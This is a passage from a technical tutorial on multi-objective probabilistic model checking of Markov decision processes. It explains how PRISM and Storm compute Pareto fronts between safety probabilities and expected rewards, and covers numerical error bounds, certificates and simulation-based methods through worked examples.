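With γ = 0.99, this equals 99q. The safety probability is not discounted, so the front is again a straight line, with an exchange rate of 99. Storm (2025) added support for discounted properties for MDPs in version 1.11.0.

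| Repair | Expected reward at a safety probability of 0.999 | Reward given up per percentage point of safety |
|---|---|---|
| k = 101 | 0.1 | 1 |
| k = 1,001 | 1 | 10 |
| k = 100,001 | 100 | 1,000 |
| γ = 0.99 | 0.099 | 0.99 |
| γ = 0.999 | 0.999 | 9.99 |

Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the expected reward given up for each unit of safety probability about ten times as large. It also removes the job that earns 5 from the Pareto front, because entering the loop with probability 0.01 then earns an expected 9.99 instead of 0.99.

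In this model, a discount of 0.99 has the same effect as a limit of 100 steps, but in other models the two can differ a great deal. If the agent needed 100 more steps to reach the loop, a limit of 100 steps would leave no time to earn anything, while the discounted reward would still be about 36q. A step limit suits a system with a known working life, while a discount suits one where later reward is worth less or the work may end at any moment.

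The designer can avoid both parameters by using the average reward per step over an infinite run. The loop has an average of 1, so entering it with probability q gives an expected average of q, and the front runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0). However, a one-time reward doesn't change an average over infinitely many steps, so the job's reward of 5 has no effect. Quatmann and Katoen's procedure can handle long-run averages and total rewards in the same query, so the designer could use an average for the loop and a total for the job. Storm (2020) has supported such combinations since version 1.6.3.

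### A modelling error or a real incentive

Forejt and colleagues treat infinite reward as a warning about the model. They call the behavior in their example unnatural and argue that allowing it would give misleading results and could hide design errors. An exchange on PRISM's user forum, *Rewards & Properties Expressions* (Sarwar and Parker, 2024), supports this view. Sarwar thought a model was incorrect in giving an infinite maximum number of lane changes. Parker replied that an infinite result means that some strategy changes lanes infinitely often within a loop. He suggested that if the model has a natural end point, it may be better to count the reward until the run reaches it.

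That does not help if the agent can avoid the end point. According to PRISM's FAQ, a query such as `R=? [ F "end" ]` returns infinity by convention whenever the probability of reaching `end` is below 1. The maximum therefore remains infinite if some strategy can keep changing lanes forever. An infinite result from this operator doesn't prove that a rewarded loop exists, because a run that gets stuck somewhere without reward also produces infinity.

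The loop may also be real, in which case the infinite result reveals an incentive to break the invariant. In the digging machine example, if the modeller added the repair action only to start the next trial, the loop is an error and should be removed. But suppose mechanics really do repair the machine, and each repair takes one step. The machine then makes ten digs on average between breakdowns and earns 20 every 11 steps, or about 1,800 in 1,000 steps. If a designer deleted the repair action to satisfy the finiteness condition, the highest reward on the front would be 20, which underestimates the incentive to dig over 1,000 steps by a factor of about 90.

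No machine runs forever, so even when the loop is real, the infinite reward comes from the model. The better repair for a real loop is to model whatever eventually ends it. If the three-state loop stops for good with probability 0.001 each time it earns reward, it earns reward 1,000 times on average, and the expected reward is 1,000q. The loop is then no longer an end component, and PRISM and Storm can answer the original query without a time limit or a discount. The exchange rate of 1,000 now depends on the failure rate, which engineers may be able to measure. If they can only guess it, the exchange rate is as arbitrary as one based on an arbitrary horizon, since a failure probability of 0.0001 would give 10,000q.

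## A team formation protocol: how PRISM and Storm compute the Pareto front

In a team formation protocol, agents form teams to carry out tasks. In 2012, Forejt and colleagues computed Pareto fronts for a model of such a protocol, maximizing both the probability that a team completes a certain task and the expected size of the team that completes it. The largest version of the model has 907,993 states. Linear programming ran out of memory on it, even for a numerical query. Their new method computed the whole front in 12.66 seconds by solving a series of single-objective problems. PRISM and Storm now both use this method by default.

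The first objective in this model is a reachability probability, so a run collects an artificial reward of 1 when it first completes the task. For an invariant, a run would instead collect the 1 when it settles in an end component without having broken the invariant, as in the linear program for the two-job machine. A reward of −1 at the first unsafe state could put both positive and negative rewards in the weighted sum, and that mix caused the error in the example with the fee and the bill. The rest of the method is the same for both kinds of objective, so we can follow it on the courier's five routes.

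### Solving one weighted sum

The program gives each objective a weight, where the weights add up to 1, and looks for the strategy with the highest weighted sum. The weights only guide the search and need not reflect how much the designer values safety. For example, the weights might be 3/23 for the reward and 20/23 for the safety probability. Multiplying both by 23 gives whole numbers without changing which strategy is best. A run then scores 3 times its fee, plus 20 if it ends without a collision.

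Value iteration stores one number for each state, the best score the courier can still collect from there. All the numbers start at 0. In each round, the program recalculates every number from those of the previous round.

| Round | Arrived | Collided | At the depot | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 30 | fast or careless |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 40 | fast |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 40 | fast |

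In round 1, the depot's number includes only the fee, because the numbers for the other two states were still 0. In round 2, it also includes what follows. The safe route scores 12 + 20 = 32, the detour 15 + 0.95 × 20 = 34, the middle route 21 + 18 = 39, the fast route 30 + 10 = 40 and the careless route 30 + 2 = 32. Round 3 changes nothing, so the program stops. In a model with cycles, the numbers usually keep changing by ever smaller amounts. By default, PRISM stops when the largest change is at most 10⁻⁶, but the error can be larger than that.

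Many pairs of reward and safety probability have a score of 40, so the program next computes each objective separately under the strategy it found, the fast route. It uses the same kind of iteration, except that the strategy now fixes every choice. The result is the point (10, 0.5) on the front.

One of the objectives can be left out of this second computation. If the score is 40 and the reward is 10, the safety probability must be (40 − 3 × 10) / 20 = 0.5. This saves a lot of memory in a large model, because each objective in the computation needs its own number for every state.

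Objectives with a step limit need a third computation. The program first solves the part of the run after the longest limit, where only the objectives without a limit still count. It then works back to the start one step at a time, counting each limited objective only in the steps within its limit. The resulting strategy may choose different actions in the same state at different steps, so it needs a step counter.

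### Closing in on the front from both sides

Each weighted sum gives the program two pieces of information. The first is an achievable point. The points found so far, their mixtures and every pair that these meet or exceed form the inner approximation, and all the pairs in it are achievable. The second is a limit. Since no strategy scores more than 40 with the weights above, no achievable pair has 3 × reward + 20 × safety probability above 40. The pairs that respect all the limits found so far form the outer approximation, and no pair outside it is achievable. The front lies between the two, and the program closes the gap as follows:

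1. Solve the weighted sums with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), which give the two ends of the front.
2. Sort the points by reward. For each pair of neighbouring points, find the corner where the limits that produced them cross.
3. If every corner is within a set distance of the inner approximation, stop.
4. Otherwise, take a corner that is further away, and choose the weights that separate it most clearly from the inner approximation. With two objectives, these are the weights that give the two neighbouring points the same score.
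5. Solve the weighted sum with these weights, add the new point and the new limit, and return to step 2.

For the courier, the program needs six weighted sums if the first one returns the careless route.

| Weights (reward, safety) | Route found | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | careless | reward ≤ 10 |
| (0, 1) | safe | safety ≤ 1 |
| (3/23, 20/23) | fast | 3 × reward + 20 × safety ≤ 40 |
| (1/13, 12/13) | middle | reward + 12 × safety ≤ 17.8 |
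| (1/31, 30/31) | safe or middle again | reward + 30 × safety ≤ 34 |
| (2/17, 15/17) | middle or fast again | 2 × reward + 15 × safety ≤ 27.5 |

After the first two sums, the limits still allow the corner (10, 1), where a courier earns 10 and never has a collision. The weights (3/23, 20/23) give the careless and safe routes the same score, so any route that beats both must lie above the line between them, as the fast route does. The corner between safe and fast is then at about (6.67, 1), and the weights for this gap lead to the middle route.

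The program has now found every vertex, but it hasn't yet shown that there are no others. The limits still allow the corners (5.8, 1) and (7.75, 0.8375), and another route could lie near either of them. The last two sums rule this out. In each, the best score equals that of the two neighbouring points, so no strategy lies above the edge between them. We used these two limits earlier to prove by hand that the courier's front has only two edges.

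Much of the work therefore goes into confirming edges. A front with v ≥ 2 vertices usually takes 2v − 1 weighted sums: two for the ends, v − 2 for the remaining vertices and v − 1 for the edges. The courier example would take five, but it took six because of the careless route.

### Points that are only weakly optimal

With weights (1, 0), safety does not count, so fast and careless both score 10 and the program may return either. The point for careless, (10, 0.1), is weakly optimal, meaning that no achievable pair is better in both parts. This holds because no strategy earns more than 10. The point is not on the front, however, because fast dominates it.

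The program can return a dominated strategy only when one of the weights is 0. If both are positive, any strategy that dominated the one found would have a higher score, so the program would have returned it. Even weights of 0.99 and 0.01 separate the two routes, with fast scoring 9.905 and careless 9.901. The weight on safety should still be large enough that the difference in scores exceeds the numerical error.

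The tie doesn't prevent the program from finding the rest of the front, since the third weighted sum still returns the point "fast". But the algorithm as Forejt and colleagues published it returns every point it collects, which may include "careless", so a designer should delete dominated points before using the list.

Ties at the safety end can be just as misleading. The robot that may slip out of its lane has a safety probability of 0.8 both when it always turns carefully and when it turns recklessly after a slip. If the weighted sum puts all the weight on safety, the program may return the first strategy, with a reward of 2, although a reward of 3.6 is available at the same safety probability. In many models an agent can also keep the invariant by doing nothing, so the safest strategy the program returns may be useless for the task.

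### The stopping distance and the units of reward

Forejt and colleagues set the stopping distance to 10⁻⁴ in their experiments. They measured it as a straight-line distance, which combines a difference in reward with a difference in probability, so the result depends on the units in which the designer states the reward.

Suppose the courier's fees are measured in a unit 100,000 times larger, so that safe pays 0.00004 and fast and careless each pay 0.0001. After the first two sums, the corner between safe and careless is only 0.00006 from safe. This is less than 10⁻⁴, so the program would stop and return a front with only safe and careless, although the middle and fast routes are far better compromises. With the original unit, the same corner is about 0.89 from the inner approximation, so the program continues.

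A designer can avoid this by choosing units in which the rewards are at least as large as the probabilities. With very large rewards, the distance at a sloping edge is almost entirely a difference in safety probability, so the stopping distance is easy to interpret. If a front looks suspiciously simple, multiplying all the rewards by 1,000 and recomputing the front is a useful check.

### Stopping early for the other two queries

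An achievability query concerns only one pair of thresholds, so the program can stop before closing every gap. It chooses weights that separate this pair from the inner approximation. It returns true when the pair falls inside the approximation, and false as soon as a new limit excludes the pair.

For thresholds of 12 on the reward and 0.5 on the safety probability, one weighted sum is enough. With weights (1, 0), no strategy earns more than 10, so the answer is false. Thresholds of 6 on the reward and 0.95 on the safety probability take five sums, because only the limit reward + 30 × safety ≤ 34 excludes them.

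For a reward of 5 and a safety probability of 0.9, the program can stop after three sums, when it has found safe, fast and careless. It builds a strategy that chooses randomly between the ones it has found, once at the start. Here the courier can take fast with probability 0.2 and safe otherwise, which gives a reward of 5.2 and a safety probability of exactly 0.9. This meets both thresholds, but the middle route, which the program stopped before finding, earns 7 at the same safety probability without a random choice. A strategy from an achievability query meets the thresholds but need not be on the front, so a designer who wants the best strategy should use a numerical query.

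In a numerical query, the program raises the threshold on the open objective as it finds better points. For the highest reward at a safety probability of at least 0.95, the two approximations close in like this:

| Points found so far | Highest reward known to be achievable | Highest reward the limits allow |
|---|---|---|
| safe, careless | 4.33 | 10 |
| safe, careless, fast | 4.6 | 7 |
| safe, careless, fast, middle | 5.5 | 6.4 |
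| the same, after confirming the edge from safe to middle | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The program stops here because the required safety probability lies on the edge from safe to middle, so it does not need to confirm the edge from middle to fast. For the largest team formation model, the numerical query took 2 weighted sums and 5.66 seconds, and the Pareto query took 6 sums and 12.66 seconds. Stopping early saves time for a single threshold, but a designer who expects to try several will usually do better to compute the whole front once.

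### The team formation results

Forejt and colleagues ran these experiments on a 2.66 GHz PC with 8 GB of memory. The times date from 2012 and do not show how fast current hardware or software versions would be. The third objective in the experiments was the probability of completing a second task.

| States | Objectives | Numerical query, linear programming | Numerical query, value iteration | Pareto query | Points |
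|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,475 | 2 | 1.37 s | 0.21 s | 0.24 s | 7 |
| 96,665 | 2 | 11.57 s | 1.08 s | 1.72 s | 7 |
| 907,993 | 2 | out of memory | 5.66 s | 12.66 s | 6 |
| 12,475 | 3 | 1.37 s | 0.18 s | 1.39 s | 57 |
| 96,665 | 3 | 10.55 s | 1.77 s | 14.55 s | 61 |
| 907,993 | 3 | out of memory | 9.49 s | 141.76 s | 57 |

The last column counts steps of the algorithm, some of which only confirm an edge. A front with v vertices normally takes 2v − 1 steps, so one that takes 7 steps would normally have 4 vertices. The number of points hardly changes with the size of the model, which is a large part of why the method scales. A model with 73 times as many states has a front about as simple, and only the individual sums take longer to compute.

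The third objective has a much larger effect. The front is then a surface with flat faces instead of a chain of line segments, and the largest model takes 57 points instead of 6. The time per point is similar, 2.5 seconds with three objectives and 2.1 with two, so most of the extra time comes from the additional points.

For one numerical query on a consensus protocol, value iteration took 0.87 seconds and linear programming took 144 seconds, the largest difference in the experiments. For the team formation protocol with 96,665 states and two objectives, value iteration was about 11 times faster. The new method could also handle step limits, and took 0.36 seconds to find the Pareto front for minimizing energy consumption and queue size in a power manager with 636 states over 300 steps.

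The running time depends on more than the number of states. A task scheduler model with 2,457,510 states, less than three times as many as the largest team formation model, took 5,362 seconds to produce a front of 10 points. That is about 536 seconds per point, some 250 times as long per point as the team formation model took. Value iteration repeats the computation for every state until the values settle, and it probably needed many more rounds for the scheduler.

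### How many vertices a front can have

The two-objective fronts in the 2012 experiments took at most 11 points, but fronts can be much more complex. Etessami and colleagues proved that some MDPs with n states have fronts with n^Ω(log n) vertices, even for two reachability objectives. This grows faster than any fixed power of n, so no method can list all the vertices in polynomial time for every model.

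Their proof starts from a route-planning problem in which every road has two costs, such as time and money. The road network consists of layers, and every road leads from one layer to the next. Earlier work had shown that the front of the two total costs can have this many vertices. Etessami and colleagues turn the network into an MDP with a red and a blue target. The agent chooses a road in each layer. If the road starts in layer i and has costs c and d, the agent goes

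- to the red target with probability 2ⁱ(2h − c) / (8h2ⁿ),
- to the blue target with probability 2ⁱ(2h − d) / (8h2ⁿ),
- to the end of the road with probability 1/2.

Here h is the highest cost of any road and n is the number of roads on a complete route. With the remaining probability, the run ends without reaching either target.

The agent gets as far as layer i with probability 1/2ⁱ, which cancels the factor 2ⁱ. Each road therefore adds (2h − c) / (8h2ⁿ) to the overall probability of reaching red, whichever layer it is in. Over a whole route, the probability is

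(2hn − total cost) / (8h2ⁿ),

so a route with a lower first cost has a higher probability of reaching red, and the same is true for the second cost and blue. Every vertex of the route-planning front then gives a vertex of the MDP's front. Each of these vertices has a deterministic memoryless strategy, which is simply a route.

In the worst case, the 2012 method needs exponentially many weighted sums in the size of the model, although each sum takes polynomial time. This is one reason to stop within a set distance of the Pareto front instead of computing every vertex. Another is that value iteration is approximate, so the program cannot reliably distinguish vertices that lie very close together.

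Etessami and colleagues show that, for any ε above 0, an approximate front can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the model and 1/ε. Their method finds a list of achievable pairs such that every achievable pair is at most 1 + ε times some pair on the list, in both expected reward and safety probability. Unlike the straight-line distance, this measure does not depend on the units of the reward. However, it is not very strict for high safety probabilities. With ε = 0.01, a pair with a safety probability of 0.99 may stand in for one with 0.999, although its risk is ten times as high.

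### PRISM and Storm in 2026

PRISM has supported multi-objective checking since version 4.1 of December 2012, according to its change list (PRISM, 2015). The current version, 4.11, came out in October (PRISM, 2026). Storm reached version 1.13.0 in May 2026. The most detailed comparison of their multi-objective features is in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), and the table below combines it with the current documentation and release notes.

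| | PRISM | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | MDPs | MDPs and Markov automata |
| Invariants and reachability | yes | yes |
| Other temporal-logic conditions | yes | only in a strict ranking |
| Expected total reward | yes | yes |
| Long-run average reward | no | yes |
| Limits along the run | number of steps | number of steps and accumulated costs |
| Objectives in a Pareto query | two | two or more |
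| Linear programming as an alternative | yes, without Pareto queries or step limits | not listed |
| Export of strategies | yes | since version 1.11.0 |

Either PRISM or Storm will work for an invariant and an expected total reward. The choice matters when only one of them supports the model or objective.

PRISM is the better choice for conditions on the order or repetition of events. Its manual includes a query that maximizes the probability of staying in good states forever while requiring a second condition to hold infinitely often with probability at least 0.9. In the 2024 comparison, Storm could handle such conditions only when the designer ranked them in strict order of priority, a feature that Storm's *Releases* lists for version 1.7.0. This may change, because RWTH Aachen's *Paper at TACAS 2026* announces algorithms by Ide, Katoen, Mertens and Quatmann for achievability queries that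 combine several such conditions with long-run averages, though the announcement does not mention a tool. *Releases* also lists unspecified improvements to multi-objective checking in Storm 1.12.0, from March 2026.

Storm is the better choice when a limit applies to every run. For the two-job machine on a battery, the objective should be the probability of finishing both jobs within the battery's capacity, rather than a threshold on expected energy. Storm has supported such objectives, with limits on several costs at once, since version 1.2.0 (2017). In PRISM, the designer would have to add the energy used so far to the state, which multiplies the number of states.

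Storm can also analyze Markov automata, in which the agent makes choices as in an MDP but some states last for a random length of time. They suit systems where timing matters, such as a machine whose repair takes two hours on average. An MDP has only discrete steps, so the designer would first have to divide time into small intervals.

PRISM has several restrictions that apply only to multi-objective queries. As noted earlier, rewards must belong to transitions, and PRISM computes values for a single initial state. It also runs these queries only in its sparse engine, which stores every transition with a nonzero probability individually. Its MTBDD engine can store a very regular model in a compact symbolic form, but it doesn't support multi-objective queries. Forejt and colleagues expected in 2012 that extending their method to the symbolic engine would be straightforward, but according to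 the manual, PRISM still doesn't support this.

PRISM's multi-objective queries also lack two features of its ordinary queries. One is fairness, the assumption that a process that is ready to act does not have to wait forever. The other is interval iteration, which computes a lower and an upper bound for each value to show how large the error can be. Without these bounds, the designer has no guarantee that the front is accurate. *Tools and Algorithms for Sound Multi-Objective Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026), by Hartmanns, Quatmann and van Wijk, addresses this problem.

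Version 4.11 added discounted rewards, linear programming for MDPs in the explicit engine, and full support for total reward, but these features may not work inside `multi(...)`. The release notes do not mention multi-objective queries in connection with any of them, and according to the manual, the explicit engine does not support such queries.

The two programs also differ in their support for Pareto queries with more than two objectives. The 2024 comparison lists PRISM's maximum as two, although Forejt and colleagues had computed fronts for three objectives in their own PRISM implementation. A designer with three objectives could first try the query in PRISM on a small model, or use Storm.

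Storm added strategy export for multi-objective queries in version 1.11.0, in September 2025. PRISM could export these strategies earlier, but with the faults that Fang ran into. Since version 4.11, PRISM can also export a strategy together with the model that results from applying it, in which all the choices have been made. One of the formats is UMB, a binary format that Storm 1.13.0 also supports. If the export works for a given strategy, the designer can check the strategy's values in the other program, which is unlikely to have the same fault as the first.

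*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* compared the speed of PRISM, Storm and a third program, EPMC, on 46 achievability queries about reachability probabilities and total rewards. Most of the thresholds were at roughly 90% of the best value for each objective alone, which makes the queries hard to decide. Storm was the fastest, and PRISM came second, slightly ahead of EPMC. All three use the 2012 method, so the difference comes from their implementations. A newer program, MOPMC, runs the computation on a graphics processor. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* reports, based on the developers' own evaluation, that MOPMC handles large models and many objectives better than PRISM and Storm.

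In the 2024 comparison, the programs disagreed on 12 of the 46 queries about whether the thresholds were achievable, which is a more important result than their speed. The timings include these queries because it was not easy to determine which answer was correct.

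## Checking a computed front: error bounds, certificates and simulation

When two programs disagree about whether any strategy meets a set of thresholds, at least one of them is wrong. Sometimes the cause is a bug. Van Wijk (2024), in *The State of Multi-Objective Model Checking*, found several mistakes in leading model checkers, traced their origins and fixed most of them. But a program without bugs can also return a wrong front, because value iteration can stop far from the true value.

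### Small changes, large errors

In this constructed example, a pump must never leak while it does a job, and each step of the model is one second. At each step, the job ends with probability 9.985 × 10⁻⁷, the pump leaks with probability 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, and otherwise it keeps running. There are no choices, so the model is a Markov chain. A run ends with probability 10⁻⁶ per second, and 0.15% of runs end in a leak. The safety probability is therefore 0.9985, which is below a threshold of 0.999.

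Value iteration can find this number by computing the probability of a leak and subtracting it from 1, or by computing the probability that the job ends without a leak, as the multi-objective method does. Both computations start at 0. The table gives the results for two stopping rules, one based on the size of the last change and one based on that change divided by the value.

| Stopping rule | Rounds | Safety probability, from leaks | Safety probability, from finished jobs |
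|---|---|---|---|
| change at most 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 0.9999999985 | 0.000001 |
| change at most 10⁻⁶ of the value | about 693,000 | 0.99925 | 0.49925 |
| true value | | 0.9985 | 0.9985 |

Each round adds only the probability that the pump stops in one particular second. This probability is tiny, but millions of seconds remain. For this pump, the remaining error is always about a million times the last change, so an error of 10⁻⁶ would require a last change of about 10⁻¹².

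Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, note that value iteration approaches a reachability probability from below. A program that computes the probability of a leak may therefore underestimate it and pass a pump that should fail the 0.999 threshold, while one that computes the probability of finishing jobs may fail a pump that is safe enough.

A threshold of 0.999 permits a risk of 0.001. The first result in the second row is off by 0.00075, which would be invisible on a plot of the front but is three quarters of the permitted risk. The error in a safety probability should be small compared with the distance from the threshold to 1.

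Numerical errors can invalidate a front's limits more easily than its points. If the courier's third weighted sum had returned 39 instead of 40, the program would have set an upper limit of 39 on 3 × reward + 20 × safety, wrongly excluding the fast route. A point is less likely to be invalid if the program maximizes both objectives and computes each value from below under the strategy it found, because that strategy then achieves at least the printed values. An answer of "true" is therefore easier to trust than "false".

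The memory-saving shortcut from the last section weakens even that. If the score is 40 and the program underestimates the reward as 9.9, subtraction gives a safety probability of (40 − 29.7) / 20 = 0.515, which is higher than the true value of 0.5.

Rounding is a separate source of error. Hartmanns points out in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* that programs round probabilities because they store them with limited precision, and this affects their results. Rounding errors are usually much smaller than the pump's, but they can determine the answer to a query whose threshold lies exactly on the front.

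### Bounds from below and above

One remedy is to run a second iteration that starts above the true value and decreases. For the pump's leak probability, it starts at 1. After n rounds, the gap between the two iterations' values is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, the probability that the pump is still running. Reducing the gap to 10⁻⁶ takes 13.8 million rounds. Rejecting the threshold of 0.999 takes about 1.1 million, because by then the lower bound on the leak probability exceeds 0.001.

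In an MDP, the upper value can stay at its initial value of 1. This happens if the agent can wait forever in some state, because waiting gives the value 1 again in every round. The program has to merge such end components first.

Quatmann and Katoen's method does not need starting values. It tracks both the probability that a run has reached the target and the probability that it is still undecided. After one round, the pump has leaked with probability 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ and stopped for either reason with probability 10⁻⁶. The ratio of these is 0.0015, which is already the exact answer because the odds are the same in every later second. In a model with many states, the ratios differ, and the smallest and largest of them give the bounds.

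In his 2023 thesis, Quatmann carries such errors through the computation of the whole front, and Storm implements the method. Suppose the program has established only that the courier's best score with weights 3 and 20 lies between 39.9 and 40.1, and that the strategy it found has a reward of at least 9.98 and a safety probability of at least 0.499. It then adds the limit 3 × reward + 20 × safety ≤ 40.1 and the point (9.98, 0.499). Apart from rounding errors, the true front must lie between the points and the limits.

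If the thresholds fall inside the remaining band, the program has to compute more precisely to decide the query. If they lie exactly on the front, as a reward of 5.5 and a safety probability of 0.95 do for the courier, it may remain undecided at any finite precision. Exact arithmetic with fractions can settle such a query, but it is slower.

Quatmann's evaluation covers models with millions of states. *Tools and Algorithms for Sound Multi-Objective Probabilistic Model Checking* provides a newer implementation in mcsta, a model checker in the Modest Toolset, which is a collection of verification programs. A 2026 revision of *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) reports some of its running times. It took 5 minutes for a grid model with 5.4 million states and 52 minutes for one with 28.3 million, and it did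 not finish within an hour on one with 128 million. These are total times, so they do not show how much time was spent on the bounds.

Error bounds are even more useful when a program builds a front out of other fronts. According to *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Watanabe and colleagues do this in compositional verification, which analyzes a large MDP in parts. An error in one part's front can then carry over into the whole system's result.

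If the designer only wants to prove a safety requirement, most of the front may not matter. *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Bao, Sakaue and Watanabe, 2026) considers robots that can fail in several ways, such as a collision, a fall or a loss of communication. The requirement might limit each probability separately or a total weighted by severity, and it must hold under every strategy. For each weighted sum of the probabilities, the program computes an upper bound that holds for all strategies and a set of failure probabilities that some strategy reaches. It reports a violation if those probabilities break the requirement, and proves safety once every combination of probabilities that the upper bounds allow meets it.

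The choice of weights strongly affects how many cases are settled and how long this takes. The best rule looks for the remaining combination that exceeds the requirement by the largest factor. With 4 to 10 kinds of failure and at most 50 weighted sums per case, it settled all 12 cases expected to be safe, using 78 sums and 105 seconds in total. Two rules that approximate the whole front settled 5 and 9 of the cases, and each took more than an hour. The experiments cover only failure probabilities, not rewards.

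### Certificates for yes and no

Bounds are only as reliable as the program that computes them. A certificate is extra output that lets a separate, much simpler program confirm the answer by testing a list of inequalities, without repeating the search.

The query is whether the digging machine can achieve both an expected reward of at least 10 and a safety probability of at least 0.6, and the answer is no. The certificate for this answer consists of a weight for each objective, here 1 and 20, and a number for each state, here 20 for intact and 0 for broken. Each number should be at least the score the machine can still collect from that state. The checker tests this for every action, including the extra action "stay forever", which earns the credit for keeping the invariant.

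| State | Action | Score now + average number of the next state | Number of this state |
|---|---|---|---|
| intact | dig | 2 + 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 20 | 20 |
| intact | rest | 0 + 20 = 20 | 20 |
| intact | stay forever | 20 × 1 = 20 | 20 |
| broken | wait | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |

For each action, the expected immediate score plus the expected number of the next state is at most the number of the current state. The score collected so far plus the number of the current state therefore cannot rise on average, so no strategy has an expected score above 20. Meeting both thresholds would require at least 10 + 20 × 0.6 = 22. The four inequalities therefore prove that none of the infinitely many strategies meets both thresholds.

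An unfinished value iteration cannot pass this test. If it stopped at 19.9 for the intact state, digging would give 2 + 0.9 × 19.9 = 19.91, which is more than 19.9, and the checker would reject the certificate. A slightly high number, such as 20.1, passes and proves a weaker limit that still excludes a score of 22.

If the thresholds can be met, the certificate contains the expected number of times some strategy takes each action, as in the linear program. Suppose the thresholds are a reward of 10 and a safety probability of 0.5. An expected 5 digs and 0.5 choices of "stay forever" meet both. The machine arrives in the intact state 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 times on average, counting the start, and acts there 5 + 0.5 = 5.5 times, so arrivals equal actions, as required. The reward is 2 × 5 = 10 and the safety probability is 0.5.

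*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) develops certificates for the probabilities of temporal-logic conditions, including invariants. It does not cover expected rewards, but the same kind of inequality works for them, as in the digging machine example. When the answer is no, the certificate shows that every strategy misses at least one threshold. The paper proves that a valid certificate for an answer exists exactly when that answer is correct.

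The certificates must also justify the end components, since a run counts as keeping an invariant only if it reaches states where it can stay safe forever. To show that all states in a component can reach each other, the certificate gives one central state and two numbers for every other state. One number falls along some path to the central state, and the other rises along some path from it. Another set of numbers, one per component, proves that the end components are as large as possible. Every action that can leave its component must have a chance of reaching a component with a lower number, so an agent that keeps taking such actions cannot stay among several components forever.

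A certificate for a "yes" answer must prove that the end components counted as satisfying objectives do satisfy them, while one for a "no" answer must prove that the program has not missed any that do. When the temporal conditions are complicated, the proof for a "no" can be long, and the certificate grows exponentially with the number of objectives, though only linearly with the size of the model.

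The 2012 method produces most of a no-certificate along the way, because optimizing a weighted sum yields the weights and the numbers. For a yes-certificate, the program must also construct the strategy and compute its expected action counts. Baier and colleagues' implementation, built on Storm, uses fractions throughout and checks the certificates in exact arithmetic, so neither early stopping nor rounding can affect the result.

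In tests on 167 MDPs, certifying end components added less than 25% to the running time for about 88% of the models where the ordinary computation finished. In the worst cases, certification nearly doubled the time or hit the 10-minute limit, mostly in models with more than 15 million states or many end components. On 165 instances of complete queries, certification often took at most twice as long as solving the query alone, but a few instances were much slower. I would accept a factor of two for a final safety check, though probably not for every draft of a model.

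A certificate can also help explain an answer. A witness subsystem is a part of the MDP that is enough to prove the claim, even if runs that leave it contribute nothing. For the robot that slips out of its lane with probability 0.2 on the way to the junction, two of the five states, the start and the slip, prove that every strategy breaks the invariant with probability at least 0.2. This witness shows a designer that changing the turns cannot bring the probability below 0.2 and that the approach to the junction needs work.

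Finding the smallest witness can take a long time. Baier and colleagues tried 12 temporal conditions on a protocol with only 128 states, allowing 10 minutes for each. Their general method finished 3, and a special method for Markov chains finished 9.

### Proofs about programs

Some models have too many states to list, or infinitely many. For these, *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* proves upper and lower bounds on a front from the text of a program with loops. In one example, a robot must travel a distance g. A fast step covers 2 units and fails with probability 0.3, while a slow step covers 1 unit and fails with probability 0.05. The objectives are the probability of reaching the goal and the expected time left.

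The highest probability of reaching the goal is 0.95^(g−2) for every distance g ≥ 2. A model checker would need a separate run for each distance to obtain this result. The best strategy is to go slowly until at most 2 units remain, then take a fast step. This last step always succeeds because the program moves the robot before it determines whether the robot fails.

The robot can therefore reach the goal and still violate the invariant "the robot never fails". With g = 5, the strategy reaches the goal with probability 0.857 but avoids failure with probability only 0.95³ × 0.7, or about 0.60. Going slowly all the way avoids failure with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. A correct proof of the 0.857 figure doesn't establish the probability of keeping the invariant.

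### Sampling strategies and simulating them

Statistical model checking simulates runs instead of searching through all states. D'Argenio and colleagues extend it to Pareto queries. One of their motivating examples, taken from work on scheduling for the GomX-3 satellite, is the trade-off between doing as much useful work as possible and keeping the probability of draining the battery low.

Their simulator represents each strategy by a single 32-bit number. Whenever a run reaches a state with several actions, the simulator hashes this number together with the state and uses the result to select an action. A strategy therefore always makes the same choice in the same state. The simulator doesn't store a table of choices, so the memory it needs does not grow with the number of states.

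These strategies are deterministic and memoryless. To make the robot careful only until it slips, the designer would have to record the slip in the state or, as D'Argenio and colleagues suggest for strategies with memory, feed more of the history into the hash function.

For each strategy, the simulator estimates every objective and calculates a confidence interval. With two objectives, the intervals form a rectangle. The pessimistic corners of these rectangles, where both objectives take their worst values, form a lower bound on the front together with their mixtures. To make the whole bound correct with probability 90%, the program has to divide the 10% error probability among all the intervals. With 100 strategies and two objectives, each interval may be wrong with probability at most 0.0005.

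High safety thresholds require many simulated runs. Establishing that a strategy is safe with probability 0.999, at that level of confidence, takes about 7,600 runs with no violations. Each run also has to end, so the method suits a task that finishes, such as the courier's trip, better than an invariant that must hold forever.

D'Argenio and colleagues propose three ways of spending a fixed number of runs:

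- **Weight vector refinement** chooses weights as the 2012 method does, then repeatedly keeps the better-scoring half of the strategies and simulates them more.
- **Fixed iteration budget** starts with one set of strategies, discards those that look dominated after each round, and divides the same number of runs among the rest.
- **Fixed strategy budget** also discards strategies that look dominated, but replaces them with new ones.

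All three finish with fresh runs of the remaining strategies. Without these runs, the result would be too optimistic, because a strategy may have done well in the selection only by luck.

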